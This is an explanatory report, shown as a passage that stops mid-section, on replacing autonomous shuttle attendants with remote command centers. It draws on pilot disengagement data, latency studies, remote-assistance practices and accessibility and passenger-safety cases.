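# Removing onboard attendants from autonomous shuttles: remote supervision, staffing and oversight

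## What does an onboard attendant do, and what is the remote alternative?

An autonomous shuttle is a small electric bus that drives itself along a short, pre-mapped route, usually at low speed. Cities, campuses and transit agencies have mostly run these shuttles on routes that are too short or have too few passengers for a full-size bus, such as between a rail station and nearby buildings. Most have carried an onboard attendant, who can stop or drive the vehicle and who helps passengers. Operators plan to remove the attendant and rely on a command center, where a team monitors, assists and dispatches a whole fleet.

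Joe Moye, chief executive of the Florida shuttle operator Beep, has compared attendants to the staff who rode in early elevators when people still distrusted the machines (de Lara, 2022, *Autonomous Vehicles in Public Transit Today…and in the Future*). Attendants do reassure people, but they also drive fairly often and do physical work that a remote supervisor cannot do through a camera and a loudspeaker.

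### The vehicle and its limits

Automated shuttles typically carry 8 to 15 passengers and reach 9 to 28 mph, according to *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024). The study covered a shuttle that Beep ran at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte in the second half of 2023. The shuttle, a boxy Navya Autonom less than 16 feet long, shared a 2.2-mile campus route with cars, buses, cyclists and golf carts. Beep capped its speed at 12 mph, and its average speed was about 6 mph. In the same year, Beep ran shuttles of the same make on the Loop, a free service with seven stops on Treasure Island in San Francisco Bay. Those vehicles had no driver's seat or steering wheel, so the attendant drove with a handheld controller when necessary, according to TTNews' *San Francisco Tests Out Driverless EV Shuttle*.

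The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle, within set limits, without a human driver. On these shuttles, it locates the vehicle by using satellite signals and matching laser scans of the surroundings (lidar) against a stored map. It follows a programmed path and brakes for obstacles.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its limits and handles its own failures, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Those limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A shuttle's domain might be one mapped loop, driven below 12 mph and not in heavy rain.

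When a Level 4 vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, or something breaks, the ADS should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Hans and Walter (2025) point out in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that the ADS can often resume driving by itself. If it cannot, the vehicle stays where it is until somebody helps.

Manufacturers designed these shuttles for Level 4, but Golchin and colleagues note that they often run at Level 3. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency's *The Loop Final Evaluation Report* (2024) classifies the Loop's vehicles as Level 3 because a safety driver had to be present and ready. A transit agency can therefore learn little from a Level 4 label about how often a person will have to step in on its streets, since the label describes what the designers intended.

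### The attendant's duties

Beep's *Operations & Service Management* lists the attendant's work as greeting passengers, explaining the service and the technology, driving manually if required, helping people with disabilities, and taking security measures when necessary. The Loop's attendants also counted riders by hand and logged every takeover. The National Academies' *The Impacts of Vehicle Automation on the Public Transportation Workforce* (2022) adds fare collection and inspections before and after each trip, and identifies who would take over each task if the operator moved to a remote desk. The table uses that division of tasks where it applies. Its entries on automation are judgments about what equipment could plausibly do.

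| Duty | What the attendant does | Where the duty could go |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over driving | Steers around a parked truck; drives on after a fault or lost signal | Screen, while the data link and sensors work; otherwise a person at the scene |
| Approving a restart | Confirms that the way is clear at an intersection or after a stop | Screen; automation as the ADS improves |
| Emergency stop | Presses the stop button if the ADS reacts late | Automation for sudden hazards; screen for slow ones |
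| Ramp and wheelchair securement | Unfolds the ramp, fastens the chair | Person at the scene; a powered ramp could automate part of it |
| Explaining the service | Answers questions about stops and the technology | Automation for announcements; screen for questions |
| Keeping order | Watches the cabin, speaks to troublesome riders | Screen to notice and to speak; person at the scene to step in |
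| Emergencies | Calls for help, gets people out | Screen for the call; person at the scene for anything physical |
| Talking to police and firefighters | Explains the vehicle and moves it on request | Screen, by voice link; person at the scene if the vehicle will not move |
| Daily checks | Inspects tires, sensors and ramp; drives a test lap | Person at the depot; automation for sensor self-tests |
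| Keeping records | Counts riders, logs takeovers | Automation |

Wheelchair boarding is the hardest attendant task to move to remote staff. In four months and 1,177 boardings, Loop attendants deployed the ramp 18 times and secured a wheelchair five times. The numbers are small, but a service that cannot provide this help excludes the riders who need it. The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT, 2025) concluded from its own pilot of self-driving vans that no vehicle platform could then load and unload a wheelchair passenger autonomously, so a human operator had to do it.

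Attendants spend more of the day talking. Loop shuttles waited at stops for an average of 1.6 to 2.3 minutes. The agency estimated that a city bus with the same few passengers would need about 10 seconds. It attributed the difference to attendants answering riders' questions, reporting their status to Beep's command center and filing reports. Shift changes and breaks lengthened the wait at two of the stops. Much of this work could be handled by a screen or eliminated.

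Before the Loop opened, its organizers held workshops with first responders and city bus operators. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency reports that having attendants aboard eased many of the concerns these groups raised. A service without attendants has to address those concerns another way.

Attendants have not always been reliable as a last line of defense against crashes. On August 23, 2023, a week after the Loop opened, a car rolled through a stop sign and turned left into a shuttle's path. The ADS had tracked the car and braked hard, but the vehicles collided. The attendant did not press the emergency stop button. Doing so might have stopped the shuttle sooner and perhaps avoided the collision. Nobody was hurt. Beep then slowed its shuttles at that intersection and retrained its staff.

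This minor collision illustrates a familiar problem, though it can't show how reliable attendants are in general. A person who has watched a machine drive correctly for hours may not react in the second when it matters. A remote worker watching several vehicles over delayed video would be in an even worse position, so the ADS has to take over the split-second part of the attendant's job.

### How often attendants took over

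Evaluators usually count disengagements, the times when the vehicle leaves autonomous mode and the attendant drives. The Loop has one of the clearest published records. Its shuttles disengaged 358 times over 3,015 miles and 1,050 service hours, or about once every 8.4 miles or three hours of service.

Another road user, typically a vehicle standing too close to the shuttle's path, caused 57% of the takeovers. These takeovers clustered on a narrow residential street full of parked cars and near a fire station where emergency vehicles waited outside. Objects in the path caused 16%, and lost signals and fault codes caused most of the rest.

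The takeover rate did not improve steadily during the pilot. Dividing each month's mileage by its takeovers gives about 10 miles per takeover in the first month, 9 in the second, 7 in the third and 10 in the last. Road construction probably explains part of the dip. The takeover total also seems to leave out some human input, because attendants routinely navigated stop-controlled intersections and none of the listed causes covers that.

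The Charlotte shuttle's disengagements seem to have been similar in frequency but different in cause. Golchin and colleagues report a total of 244, although their counts by cause add up to 267. The shuttle made 825 trips, which at the length of the route comes to about 1,815 miles, or an estimated one disengagement every seven miles. The true rate was probably higher, since the researchers discarded events recorded more than 50 feet from the route and kept signal losses only at intersections.

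The largest group, 119 events, occurred at traffic lights, where the shuttle had trouble keeping its data link with the signals and the attendant drove through manually. Other road users caused 49 events. Overgrown vegetation caused 24, but this problem largely ended after the campus trimmed the branches in August.

The causes matter more than the totals for anyone planning to remove the attendant. A remote agent can help with a parked van by seeing it on camera and approving a way around. A city can deal in advance with overgrown branches and traffic lights that fail to communicate. Lost signal is harder to handle remotely. On the Loop, this category covered satellite positioning, its correction signal and the 5G cellular link, and a shuttle that has lost its cellular link may also have lost the connection a remote agent would use to help.

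All these figures describe two low-speed services that used the same make of vehicle in 2023. Shuttle operators have since begun to change vehicles. METRO Magazine reported in April 2026 that Beep had joined with MOIA America to offer the ID. Buzz, a van with a Mobileye driving system.

In the goMARTI pilot in Grand Rapids, a small town in Minnesota, May Mobility ran on-demand vans with an operator always behind the wheel. The vans drove about 224,900 miles between October 2022 and December 2024. The share of driving done in autonomous mode rose from 30.5% in January 2023 to between 87% and 93% in every month of 2024.

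Those figures are shares of driving, not counts of takeovers, so they can't be compared with the Loop's rate. The service also used faster vehicles and had no fixed route. Some of the gain came from better software, and some from slower winter speeds and from sending the vans along main roads that the city plows first. The lidar could not work below 0°F, so operators drove by hand in those conditions. Even at 90% autonomy, a person did about a tenth of the driving. To remove that person, a service provider would have to find another way to do that driving or cancel the trips that need it.

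### Monitoring, assistance and driving from a distance

Remote monitoring means watching vehicle data and video without influencing how the vehicle drives. For example, an agent is monitoring when they see on a display that a shuttle's door has not closed.

Remote assistance means giving the ADS information, approval or a suggested path while the ADS keeps driving. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, give the example of a vehicle that detects something ahead it cannot interpret. A person looks at the image, recognizes a shadow and tells the ADS it is safe to continue, and the ADS does the steering and braking.

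Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating the vehicle from a distance. For example, a remote driver at a desk might use camera feeds and a steering wheel to take a shuttle through roadworks where the lane markings are gone, then hand control back to the automated driving system.

Hans and Walter argue that remote driving handles long or confusing disruptions better than remote assistance, because the person can take over while the vehicle is moving, whereas assistance starts only after the vehicle has stopped and solves one local problem. They concede that remote driving needs a faster and steadier network connection. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the two based their argument on a long-distance truck, not on trials with shuttles. Their argument is weaker for shuttles, because stopping before each request is far less disruptive at 12 mph than on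 a highway.

Remote assistance also poses a safety problem. Within its operational design domain, the ADS still avoids collisions, whatever the agent suggests. But if an agent tells it to proceed through an area where it has detected an object, it may disregard that object. Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent must then watch continuously until the vehicle is back inside its domain. While watching, the agent cannot help another shuttle.

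Authors and standards define remote monitoring, assistance and driving differently. Hans and Walter treat monitoring as a separate mode and allow it to include some high-level commands. Shi and colleagues do not make it a separate category because, they argue, people monitor in order to do something else. They distinguish assistance from driving by where the vehicle's software uses the human input. Input that feeds into perception or planning is assistance, even if the person produced it by turning a steering wheel, while input that goes straight to the controls is driving. They also describe a scheme with a further category, "remote intervention", for actions such as ordering a safe stop, releasing a vehicle to start or sounding its horn. Other definitions count approving a restart as assistance.

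SAE's standard allows a remote driver to sit even inside the vehicle, provided that the person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. By that definition, the Loop's attendants, who used handheld controllers, were arguably already remote drivers. A company's claim that its staff never drive remotely therefore means little unless the company says which definition it is using.

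### Who works in a command center

Command centers existed before anyone removed an attendant. Beep monitored each shuttle's sensor data, video and condition from its command center while attendants rode aboard, as de Lara describes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company ran shuttles without attendants in Jacksonville to carry test samples at a hospital. When a shuttle carries passengers without an attendant, command center staff are no longer just backup and must be the first to respond when someone has a question or needs a ramp.

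The National Academies divide the remote work between two main jobs. A remote operator covers several vehicles at a time, helping any that meet a situation they cannot handle, answering passengers' video calls and checking the interiors on camera. A dispatcher, probably in the same room, manages routes and the system as a whole and directs the remote operators.

Rudin, Lettie and colleagues visited operations centers for the research organization MITRE. Their paper, *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (2025), separates the functions further, distinguishing between remote assistance, rider support, incident response and monitoring of the fleet's performance. *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications* (2026), a US national laboratory paper that compares such centers with the control rooms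 of automated trains, adds handling weather, police and emergency events. A small shuttle service will probably give several of these roles to one person. "Remote agent" covers any command center worker who deals directly with a vehicle or its passengers.

Three terms describe a center's staffing and workload. The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles in service for each remote agent on duty. A post is one position that must be filled throughout service hours, usually by several people in shifts. Handling time is how long one request occupies an agent.

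Some of the attendant's work goes to local staff rather than to the remote center. Under the National Academies scheme, service workers at the depot take over the inspections, mechanics need new skills with sensors and electronics, and street supervisors become more important because, with no operator aboard, they may be the first to arrive when something goes wrong. A field responder is a local worker sent to a vehicle that cannot be helped remotely, for example to change a flat tire. Rudin and colleagues note that a center may be outside the area where its vehicles run, but that it still needs local teams for recovery, maintenance and knowledge of the area.

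## How does a command center help a shuttle that cannot continue?

On the Loop, attendants most often took over because a vehicle was standing too close to the shuttle's path. Without an attendant, the ADS and a remote agent have to handle such situations together, such as when a delivery van stops in the shuttle's lane on a two-way street.

### A delivery van blocks the lane

The shuttle's sensors detect the van, and the ADS stops the shuttle behind it. The ADS may have found a way around, but the path crosses the center line, and some operators require a person's permission for that. Rudin and colleagues describe this as a common reason for calling an agent. Without permission, the shuttle would typically wait until the van left.

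The ADS raises an alert and sends video, sensor data and, in some systems, the path it proposes. The agent then has to understand a street they may not have been watching. Rudin and colleagues describe a research workstation with seven screens for this job. Three show live video, three show the vehicle's condition, incoming requests and a map, and the seventh is a touchscreen on which the agent can mark out a path.

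The agent checks whether the van is parked or just waiting in traffic, and whether the oncoming lane is clear. If the path looks reasonable, the agent approves it. The ADS compares the path with what its sensors currently detect and either moves or waits. According to the experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the agent then monitors the vehicle until they disconnect, and can intervene if something goes wrong.

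Developers have published few timings for these steps, and most of those come from robotaxis. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers about their remote assistance, and his office published the replies. They include *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the truck developer Aurora, and letters from the robotaxi operator Waymo and from May Mobility, which ran the goMARTI vans. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office that compares the replies, lists average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds (ms) to at least 300 ms. The table uses that range and assumes the missing values for a shuttle traveling at 12 mph.

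| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle detects the van and brakes to a stop | 4 s | Assumption: gentle braking |
| ADS waits for the van to move, then raises an alert | 10 s | Assumption |
| Alert and first video reach the command center | 0.1–0.3 s | Developers' average delays |
| Agent opens the request, studies the scene and answers | 15 s | Assumption: an agent is free |
| Answer reaches the shuttle | 0.1–0.3 s | Developers' average delays |
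| ADS checks the answer and waits for a gap in traffic | 5 s | Assumption |
| Shuttle passes the van while the agent watches | 10 s | Assumption |

On these assumptions, the event lasts about 45 seconds, of which transmission takes less than one second. Even at May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 ms, sending the alert and the answer would take only one second in total. The wait for a free agent, which depends on staffing, and the time the agent needs to understand the scene matter much more.

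Waymo said in its reply that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds." Its agents also handle simple questions, such as whether a cabin is clean, so judging a path into an oncoming lane may take longer than the average. Rudin and colleagues suggest a baseline from studies of drivers sitting in partly automated cars, who took control an average of 2.7 seconds after an alert, with a range from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. A remote agent has probably seen less of the street beforehand than those drivers had.

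The agent spends about 30 seconds here, half of it watching the shuttle after answering in case it gets stuck halfway around the van.

### Approval, input and request

Rudin and colleagues divide remote assistance into three types of interaction: approval, input and request.

In an approval, the ADS proposes one or more options, and the agent confirms or selects one. The van example is an approval because the ADS had already found a path and needed permission to use it.

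In an input, the ADS still asks for help, but the agent has to supply the solution. If the ADS finds no path around the van, the agent might draw one through an empty parking bay. An agent can also identify an object that the ADS could not classify. Designers are still comparing ways for agents to give input. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of guiding vehicles past road works. Its 23 participants handled requests from up to four vehicles at once.

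In a request, the agent starts the interaction, such as by telling a shuttle to stop, changing its destination or marking a street to be avoided. After a Waymo robotaxi struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the curb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The ADS is responsible for safe motion in all three types and should refuse any instruction it can't carry out safely. The agent has the least responsibility in an approval and more in an input, where the agent can design a bad path as well as misjudge one. A request also depends on somebody noticing that the shuttle needs one, because the ADS has not asked for help.

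### Why the shuttle usually stops first

Developers told MITRE that their vehicles request assistance, receive it and act on it while completely stopped, but Motional told Markey that its robotaxis are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they get help.

Stopping gives the agent time to understand the street. If that takes 15 seconds, a shuttle still moving at 12 mph would travel about 260 feet before it got an answer. Delayed video also matters less when the shuttle is stopped, although other road users keep moving. If no answer comes, the shuttle can stay where it is.

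A stopped shuttle blocks the lane, so Rudin and colleagues suggest alerting agents earlier where possible. They propose a database of places where vehicles often need help, which would prompt an agent to watch as a vehicle approaches one. This should suit fixed-route shuttles, since they tend to have trouble in the same places, as the Loop's shuttles did. But earlier alerts bring more false alarms, according to an aviation study they cite, and each false alarm would distract an agent from other shuttles.

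Rudin and colleagues want operators to plan for giving remote instructions to moving vehicles, even if they normally help only stationary ones, because some instructions can't wait until a shuttle stops. For example, an agent who sees a shuttle heading toward a fire scene has to be able to stop it.

### What remote driving adds, and what it demands

Sometimes a suggested path isn't enough. The van's driver may have put out cones, and a worker may be waving traffic through a gap that the ADS treats as blocked. A remote driver could steer the shuttle through, but every steering correction would then depend on the data link.

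Two delays add up in remote driving. Video delay, or glass-to-glass latency, is the time between something happening in front of the camera and the remote driver's screen showing it. Control delay is the time between the remote driver turning the wheel and the vehicle responding.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) tested a converted Kia on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg, using an ordinary phone as its modem. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, measured both delays together. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), from a third team, measured video delay with a flashing light and a sensor on the screen. The last column of the table converts these results into the distance a shuttle covers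 at 12 mph.

| Source | Delay measured | Result | Distance at 12 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testouri and colleagues | Video over 5G | 202 ms on average, with peaks above 300 ms | 3.6 ft on average, over 5 ft at the peaks |
| *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* | Video, plus a typical 5G link | About 170–180 ms | About 3 ft |
| Provost and colleagues | Video and steering, over 4G and 5G | About 500 ms | About 9 ft |

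Provost and colleagues found that control delay made up as much as 60% of the total delay. A company that reports only its video delay may be leaving out more than half of the total. The researchers tested a parked car, so their results don't show how the delay varies as a vehicle moves through the network.

There is no agreed limit on delay. Markey's office found no federal standard for remote assistance delay and cited research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Provost and colleagues cite one study in which performance began to degrade at 100 ms and became unacceptable beyond 500 ms, and another that recommended a maximum of 170 ms. Their own result of half a second is at or above all these thresholds.

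Testouri and colleagues judged their system safe at low speeds, below 20 km/h (about 12 mph), even though the steering sometimes took as long as 750 ms to respond. The Charlotte shuttle, capped at 12 mph, would just fit within that limit, but a faster van with the same equipment would exceed it. They based this judgment on tests of delay and steering response, not on a record of safe trips in traffic.

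Robotaxi companies that allow some direct control set even lower speed limits. Tesla says in its reply that remote driving is a last resort that can begin only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, but told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training. Such limits reduce the likely harm from a collision but can't rule one out. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed a federal crash report for an incident classified as a remote operator collision.

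A remote driver also needs a wide, continuous view. The Kia in Luxembourg sent 30 frames per second from a single camera with a 170-degree field of view. In *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed six people who had remotely driven a truck in northeast England. The drivers had used three screens that covered about 180 degrees, and they found the view slightly limited. The researchers recommended a 360-degree view, which would mean sending more video.

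Remote assistance needs less bandwidth than remote driving, so Hans and Walter consider it more robust where network coverage is weak or variable. If the video freezes, an agent helping a parked shuttle can wait for it to recover, but a remote driver halfway around a van cannot.

### When the link fails

Operators can reduce the risk of losing a connection by using several networks. Designated Driver, which supplied the remote system for an early shuttle trial by Texas A&M University, used four cellular links from different providers, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Far and Away*. Rudin and colleagues write that a vehicle with a weak connection could send only basic data while it tries to restore the full feed. They also recommend mapping coverage so that vehicles can avoid poor areas. A fixed-route shuttle can't easily change course, but its operator can test the whole route for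 dead spots before opening the service.

If the connection fails completely, developers expect the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars also stop themselves if they lose the connection while an agent is helping.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in this plan. A vehicle may need help because it has reached the edge of its operational design domain, for instance at a construction site. If the connection drops while a remote driver is guiding it through the site, the driver can no longer control the vehicle, and the ADS is in conditions outside its design limits. Neither can be relied on to bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

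Several of the same authors had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle braking in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and concluded that this could be unsafe under their assumptions. They now propose a dedicated onboard system for reaching a minimal risk condition, and would allow remote operation only where that system can do so. The proposal would let remote-driving companies such as Vay, with which co-author Hans is affiliated, make a safety case without promising a perfect network.

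In the van example, the worst place to lose the link is in the oncoming lane, where a stopped shuttle could be hit. A sensible precaution would be to approve the maneuver only when the ADS can finish it without further help. A fleet-wide outage is a larger problem because many shuttles may stop at once.

### What the agent misses, and when someone has to go

An attendant can hear a siren, notice a child at the edge of their vision and feel the shuttle brake unusually hard. A remote agent can perceive only what the equipment transmits. Motional's agents receive exterior video and sensor data but no sound or video from the cabin. The robotaxi company Zoox gives its agents sound and shows them what the ADS intends to do next, which an attendant might not be able to see.

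Better equipment can restore some of what remote drivers cannot see, hear or feel from a command center. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote-driving stations with 360-degree video and headsets that play sounds from outside the vehicle. The drivers Li and colleagues interviewed missed the feel of the steering wheel, pedals and moving vehicle. Testouri and colleagues used a steering wheel with force feedback and a seat on a moving platform to imitate those sensations, but the imitations still depend on data from the vehicle and can arrive late.

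The attendant's stop button is harder to replace. A remote stop command takes longer to arrive, but the more serious problem is that nobody may be watching. Waymo told Markey that its agents don't continuously monitor particular vehicles but respond to requests from the ADS. If the ADS doesn't detect its own mistake, it won't send a request. An attendant might notice the mistake, although the Loop collision showed that an attendant can miss it too. A shuttle operator could assign agents to watch continuously, but each agent could then cover fewer vehicles.

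Some problems require a field responder at the shuttle. Tesla's remote agents can restart systems, unlock doors and move a vehicle a short distance, which may resolve a software fault or an awkward stopping position. They can't clean a blocked sensor, free a jammed ramp or inspect damage after a collision. A responder also has to recover a shuttle that needs help but has no working connection.

Rudin and colleagues call these visits vehicle recovery events and recommend tracking them, because they can disrupt traffic and cost operators a lot of money. Assuming a responder takes 10 minutes to reach a shuttle on a two-mile route, the stop would last more than 13 times as long as the van event. The best argument for limited remote driving on shuttle routes is probably that a remote driver who can move a stranded vehicle out of a traffic lane keeps other road users from having to wait for the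 responder.

If no responder is nearby, emergency services may have to deal with the stopped shuttle. *When Stopping Fails* reviews incidents in which police or firefighters had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand, which took time away from more urgent duties.

### Is remote assistance safety-critical?

Developers argue that an agent's mistake shouldn't make a vehicle unsafe, because the ADS always keeps control. Waymo summarizes this position in the title of *Advice not control* (2026). Aurora requires that a truck remain safe even if an agent never responds. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not follow guidance based on outdated video if the guidance conflicted with current conditions or created a safety risk.

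Waymo offers the most detailed evidence. Its agents don't help with split-second collision avoidance. With each software update, Waymo checks that the automated driving system (ADS) refuses unsafe path suggestions. Waymo gave Markey an example in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter the path. TÜV SÜD, a certification organization, audited the remote assistance program in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

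This argument works well when an answer is late or a bad path leads toward something the sensors can see. It is much weaker when the agent supplies a fact that the ADS could not establish for itself. If the agent reports whether the van is parked, the ADS may have little information to check the answer against. The NTSB describes a case in which an agent wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo robotaxi's query about a school bus's active signals, and the robotaxi drove past the bus.

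An agent could make a similar mistake with the delivery van by taking the last vehicle in a traffic queue for a parked van and approving a path around it. The shuttle would then pull into the oncoming lane with no gap to return to. The ADS would remain in control throughout and could still brake for an approaching car, but the agent's approval would have put the shuttle in danger.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to how companies frame the issue. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Who holds the controls is only part of that question.

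Rudin and colleagues want operators to develop, test and run remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is enough evidence that it doesn't introduce safety risks. They accept that command centers are mainly meant to keep vehicles moving efficiently, but early systems may affect safety, and the line between safety-critical and merely useful functions is not well defined. Operators would therefore have to include agents, displays and data links in the vehicle's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a service is safe enough.

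Public evidence doesn't yet justify relaxing that standard. Motional told Markey that remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss, but it did not say how many interactions this covered. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their agents intervene.

Those counts would help put crash records in context, but they wouldn't settle the question. Rudin and colleagues point out that two fleets of identical vehicles could have very different numbers of requests if only one fleet's vehicles need permission to cross a center line. The fleet with more requests may even be safer. They recommend tracking both collisions that happen immediately after an agent was involved and cases where an agent had to order a vehicle to stop.

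A shuttle operator could also test how the shuttle responds to wrong answers on a closed course. Staff would tell the ADS that a traffic queue is a parked van, or that a closed lane is open, and record how often the shuttle acts on the answer and where it ends up.

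## How are passengers looked after when no staff are on board?

A command center has to look after passengers as well as help the shuttle drive. Four situations test how well it can do this: a wheelchair user boarding, a passenger falling, a passenger collapsing, and one passenger threatening another.

### A wheelchair user boards

An attendant unfolds the ramp, guides the rider into the wheelchair space, straps the chair to the floor and offers a seat belt. At the rider's stop, the attendant reverses these steps.

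US law requires most of this help. The Department of Transportation's regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require a transit operator's staff to help with ramps, lifts and securement when a rider asks or needs it, even if the staff have to leave their seats. A vehicle no longer than 22 feet, which includes most shuttles, needs at least one place to secure a wheelchair. The securing equipment, which may be automatic, must keep an occupied chair from moving more than 2 inches in normal driving. An operator can insist on securing a chair, but it can't turn a rider away because its equipment doesn't fit that chair.

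These rules were written with a driver in mind and set no deadline for a helper to reach the vehicle. Regulators of driverless services have not always filled the gap. California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, set no specific accessibility standards in its November 2020 decision, according to Riggs and Pande. Instead, it required companies to submit passenger safety plans explaining how they would provide accessible service.

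A remote agent could see a rider in a wheelchair on an exterior camera, hold the shuttle at the stop, lower a powered ramp and give directions over a loudspeaker. The agent would also have to check the curb. *When Stopping Fails* gives the example of a vehicle that parks correctly beside a curb ramp but doesn't recognize that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. Other riders may need help too. A blind passenger may need a sound to find the door, and a deaf passenger can't use a voice intercom.

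Securing a wheelchair is the hardest step to automate. Some full-size city buses have rear-facing stations with powered arms that grip the chair at the press of a button. Engineers have also developed docking systems that lock onto a frame fitted to the chair, but an operator using one would still have to carry riders whose chairs lack the frame. Both systems take up floor space, which small shuttles lack, as TrafficInfraTech (2025) notes. It reports that services still use onboard staff to deploy ramps and secure wheelchairs.

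Tests specific to automated buses have been limited. SIP-adus, a Japanese government program on automated driving, planned to build and evaluate mock-ups of an electric ramp, a wheelchair fixture and a flip-up seat between 2020 and 2021. Mock-ups can show whether riders can reach and use the equipment, but not whether it will hold a wheelchair in place when the shuttle brakes hard.

Until such equipment is proven on shuttles, someone has to come and fasten the straps. If a field responder takes 10 minutes to reach a shuttle on a two-mile route, as assumed earlier, a wheelchair user could wait 10 minutes at each end of a trip. A one-mile ride at the Charlotte shuttle's average speed of 6 mph would itself take 10 minutes. The responder could avoid the second wait by riding along, but would then be an attendant for that trip. Asking wheelchair users to book ahead would shorten the delay, but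 they would lose the turn-up-and-go service that other passengers get.

### A passenger falls when the shuttle brakes hard

On February 20, 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile pulled away from a stop in Linden, a residential neighborhood of Columbus, Ohio, then stopped suddenly while traveling at 7.1 mph. One of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024) by Smart Columbus, which ran the service. The stop also flung the attendant across the shuttle, according to Duncan's *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (2020).

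Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. It wanted to examine "safety issues related to both vehicle technology and operations," according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020).

EasyMile found that the shuttle had braked as designed because its steering deviated slightly from what its safety rules allowed. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that the company called this the safest response and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly. That comparison does not help the passenger much, because tram riders expect jolts and hold on, while someone in a slow shuttle on a quiet street may not.

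In May 2020, NHTSA set conditions for lifting the suspension. EasyMile had to install seat belts, a recorded warning about sudden stops and more signs. It also had to give attendants more safety training, measure their performance and provide an alternative handheld control. EasyMile separately adjusted the rules that trigger a stop. Smart Columbus (2020) said the adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

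An independent review panel that Smart Columbus convened led to further changes, several of which depended on the attendant. After an incident, the attendant was to tell passengers what would happen next, place a warning triangle on the road and avoid moving the shuttle unless a supervisor or the police said to. If it had to move, the attendant was to drive it manually.

The belts, signs and recorded warnings would work just as well on an unattended shuttle. An agent could take over talking with passengers and check on camera whether they had fastened their belts. Rudin and colleagues recommend that staff contact riders who haven't. But a belt can't protect someone who is standing up to get off. A responder would also still have to put out the warning triangle.

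The agent also needs to know when someone has fallen. Rudin and colleagues note that operators often extract hard-braking events from vehicle logs afterward and suggest that some of this information would be useful in real time. On a shuttle, a hard stop could open the intercom and show an agent the cabin. The agent could then ask whether anyone was hurt and keep the shuttle still until they had an answer. Calling an ambulance would take no longer than it would with an attendant aboard, but nobody from the operator would be there to check the passenger for injuries, help them up or sit with them until it came.

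Talking to passengers soon after a sudden stop matters even if nobody is hurt. In *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle*, Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021) put 16 volunteers through an unexpected stop in an EasyMile shuttle with no staff aboard, on a closed track near Salzburg, Austria. The passengers heard nothing for 60 seconds unless they called first. Afterward, all of them said they would want to reach someone in a control room if the shuttle stopped unexpectedly. Only five wanted to talk to a person about routes or timetables.

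### A passenger collapses

An attendant who sees a passenger slump over can shake the person's shoulder, stop the shuttle and call 911. If the passenger's heart has stopped, a trained attendant can start chest compressions within about a minute.

An unconscious passenger cannot press a call button. Another passenger may press it, but if the person is alone and nobody is watching the cabin, the shuttle may continue on its route. At its average speed, the Charlotte shuttle takes about 22 minutes to complete a lap of its 2.2-mile route, and nothing in an ordinary lap would show that a silent passenger was ill.

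In *Vehicle Automation Benefits and Challenges for Passenger Transport System Beyond Automated Driving*, a 2025 presentation from a US national laboratory, Young, Lott and Duvall list a heart attack on board among the emergencies operators should foresee. They call for a general procedure that includes local emergency services, since operators can't list every emergency in advance.

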